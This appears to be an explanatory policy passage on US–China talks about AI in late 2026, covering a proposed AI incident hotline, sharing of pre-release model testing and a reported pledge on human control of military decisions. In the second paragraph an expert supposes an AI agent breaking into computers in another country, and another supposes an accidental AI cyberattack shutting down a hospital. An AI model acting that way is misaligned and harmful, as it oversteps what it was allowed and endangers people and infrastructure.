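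On 25 September the White House announced a channel for communicating with China about incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called the subject AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The statements quoted there do not mention terrorists or other non-state actors. The White House document left open who would run the channel and which incidents would count, according to Arab48. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", while Xi called for keeping it under human control.

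In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts have since suggested what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant using the channel. Chan expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would include deliberate attacks as well as accidents. She thinks both leaders should quickly learn of any incident that affects nuclear command systems.

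In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods could help against destructive actors, since a developer has to know what a model can do before deciding whether to publish it. But he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. The next round of the dialogue was due in November, but it isn't clear whether officials held one separately from the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November.

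After that meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In the same sentence, he said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first phrase could cover every drone, while the second might cover only the start of a war. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He expects mistakes to keep killing people until a catastrophic one forces governments to reconsider.

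The agreements so far therefore deal mostly with accidents and the two countries' own armed forces. This is some evidence against the idea that a common enemy brings rivals together, since the two have made more visible progress on the danger they pose to each other. In the same interview, Bessent said that a strong American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. An official who sees Chinese models as part of the threat will find it hard to work with China to contain that threat.

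Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to give anything away. Sharing information about dangerous users would also reveal how each country monitors them. George Chen, a consultant who attended the business summit in Shenzhen, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that progress was much easier on farm trade than on AI or chips.

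A hotline is the least demanding of Chan's proposals, and it would help most against a staged attack, because neither government has to identify the attacker in advance. But a government that had attacked would use the same line to deny it. A denial is more credible if that government can offer evidence, such as records from its own AI companies, and if the two governments have dealt honestly with smaller incidents before. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
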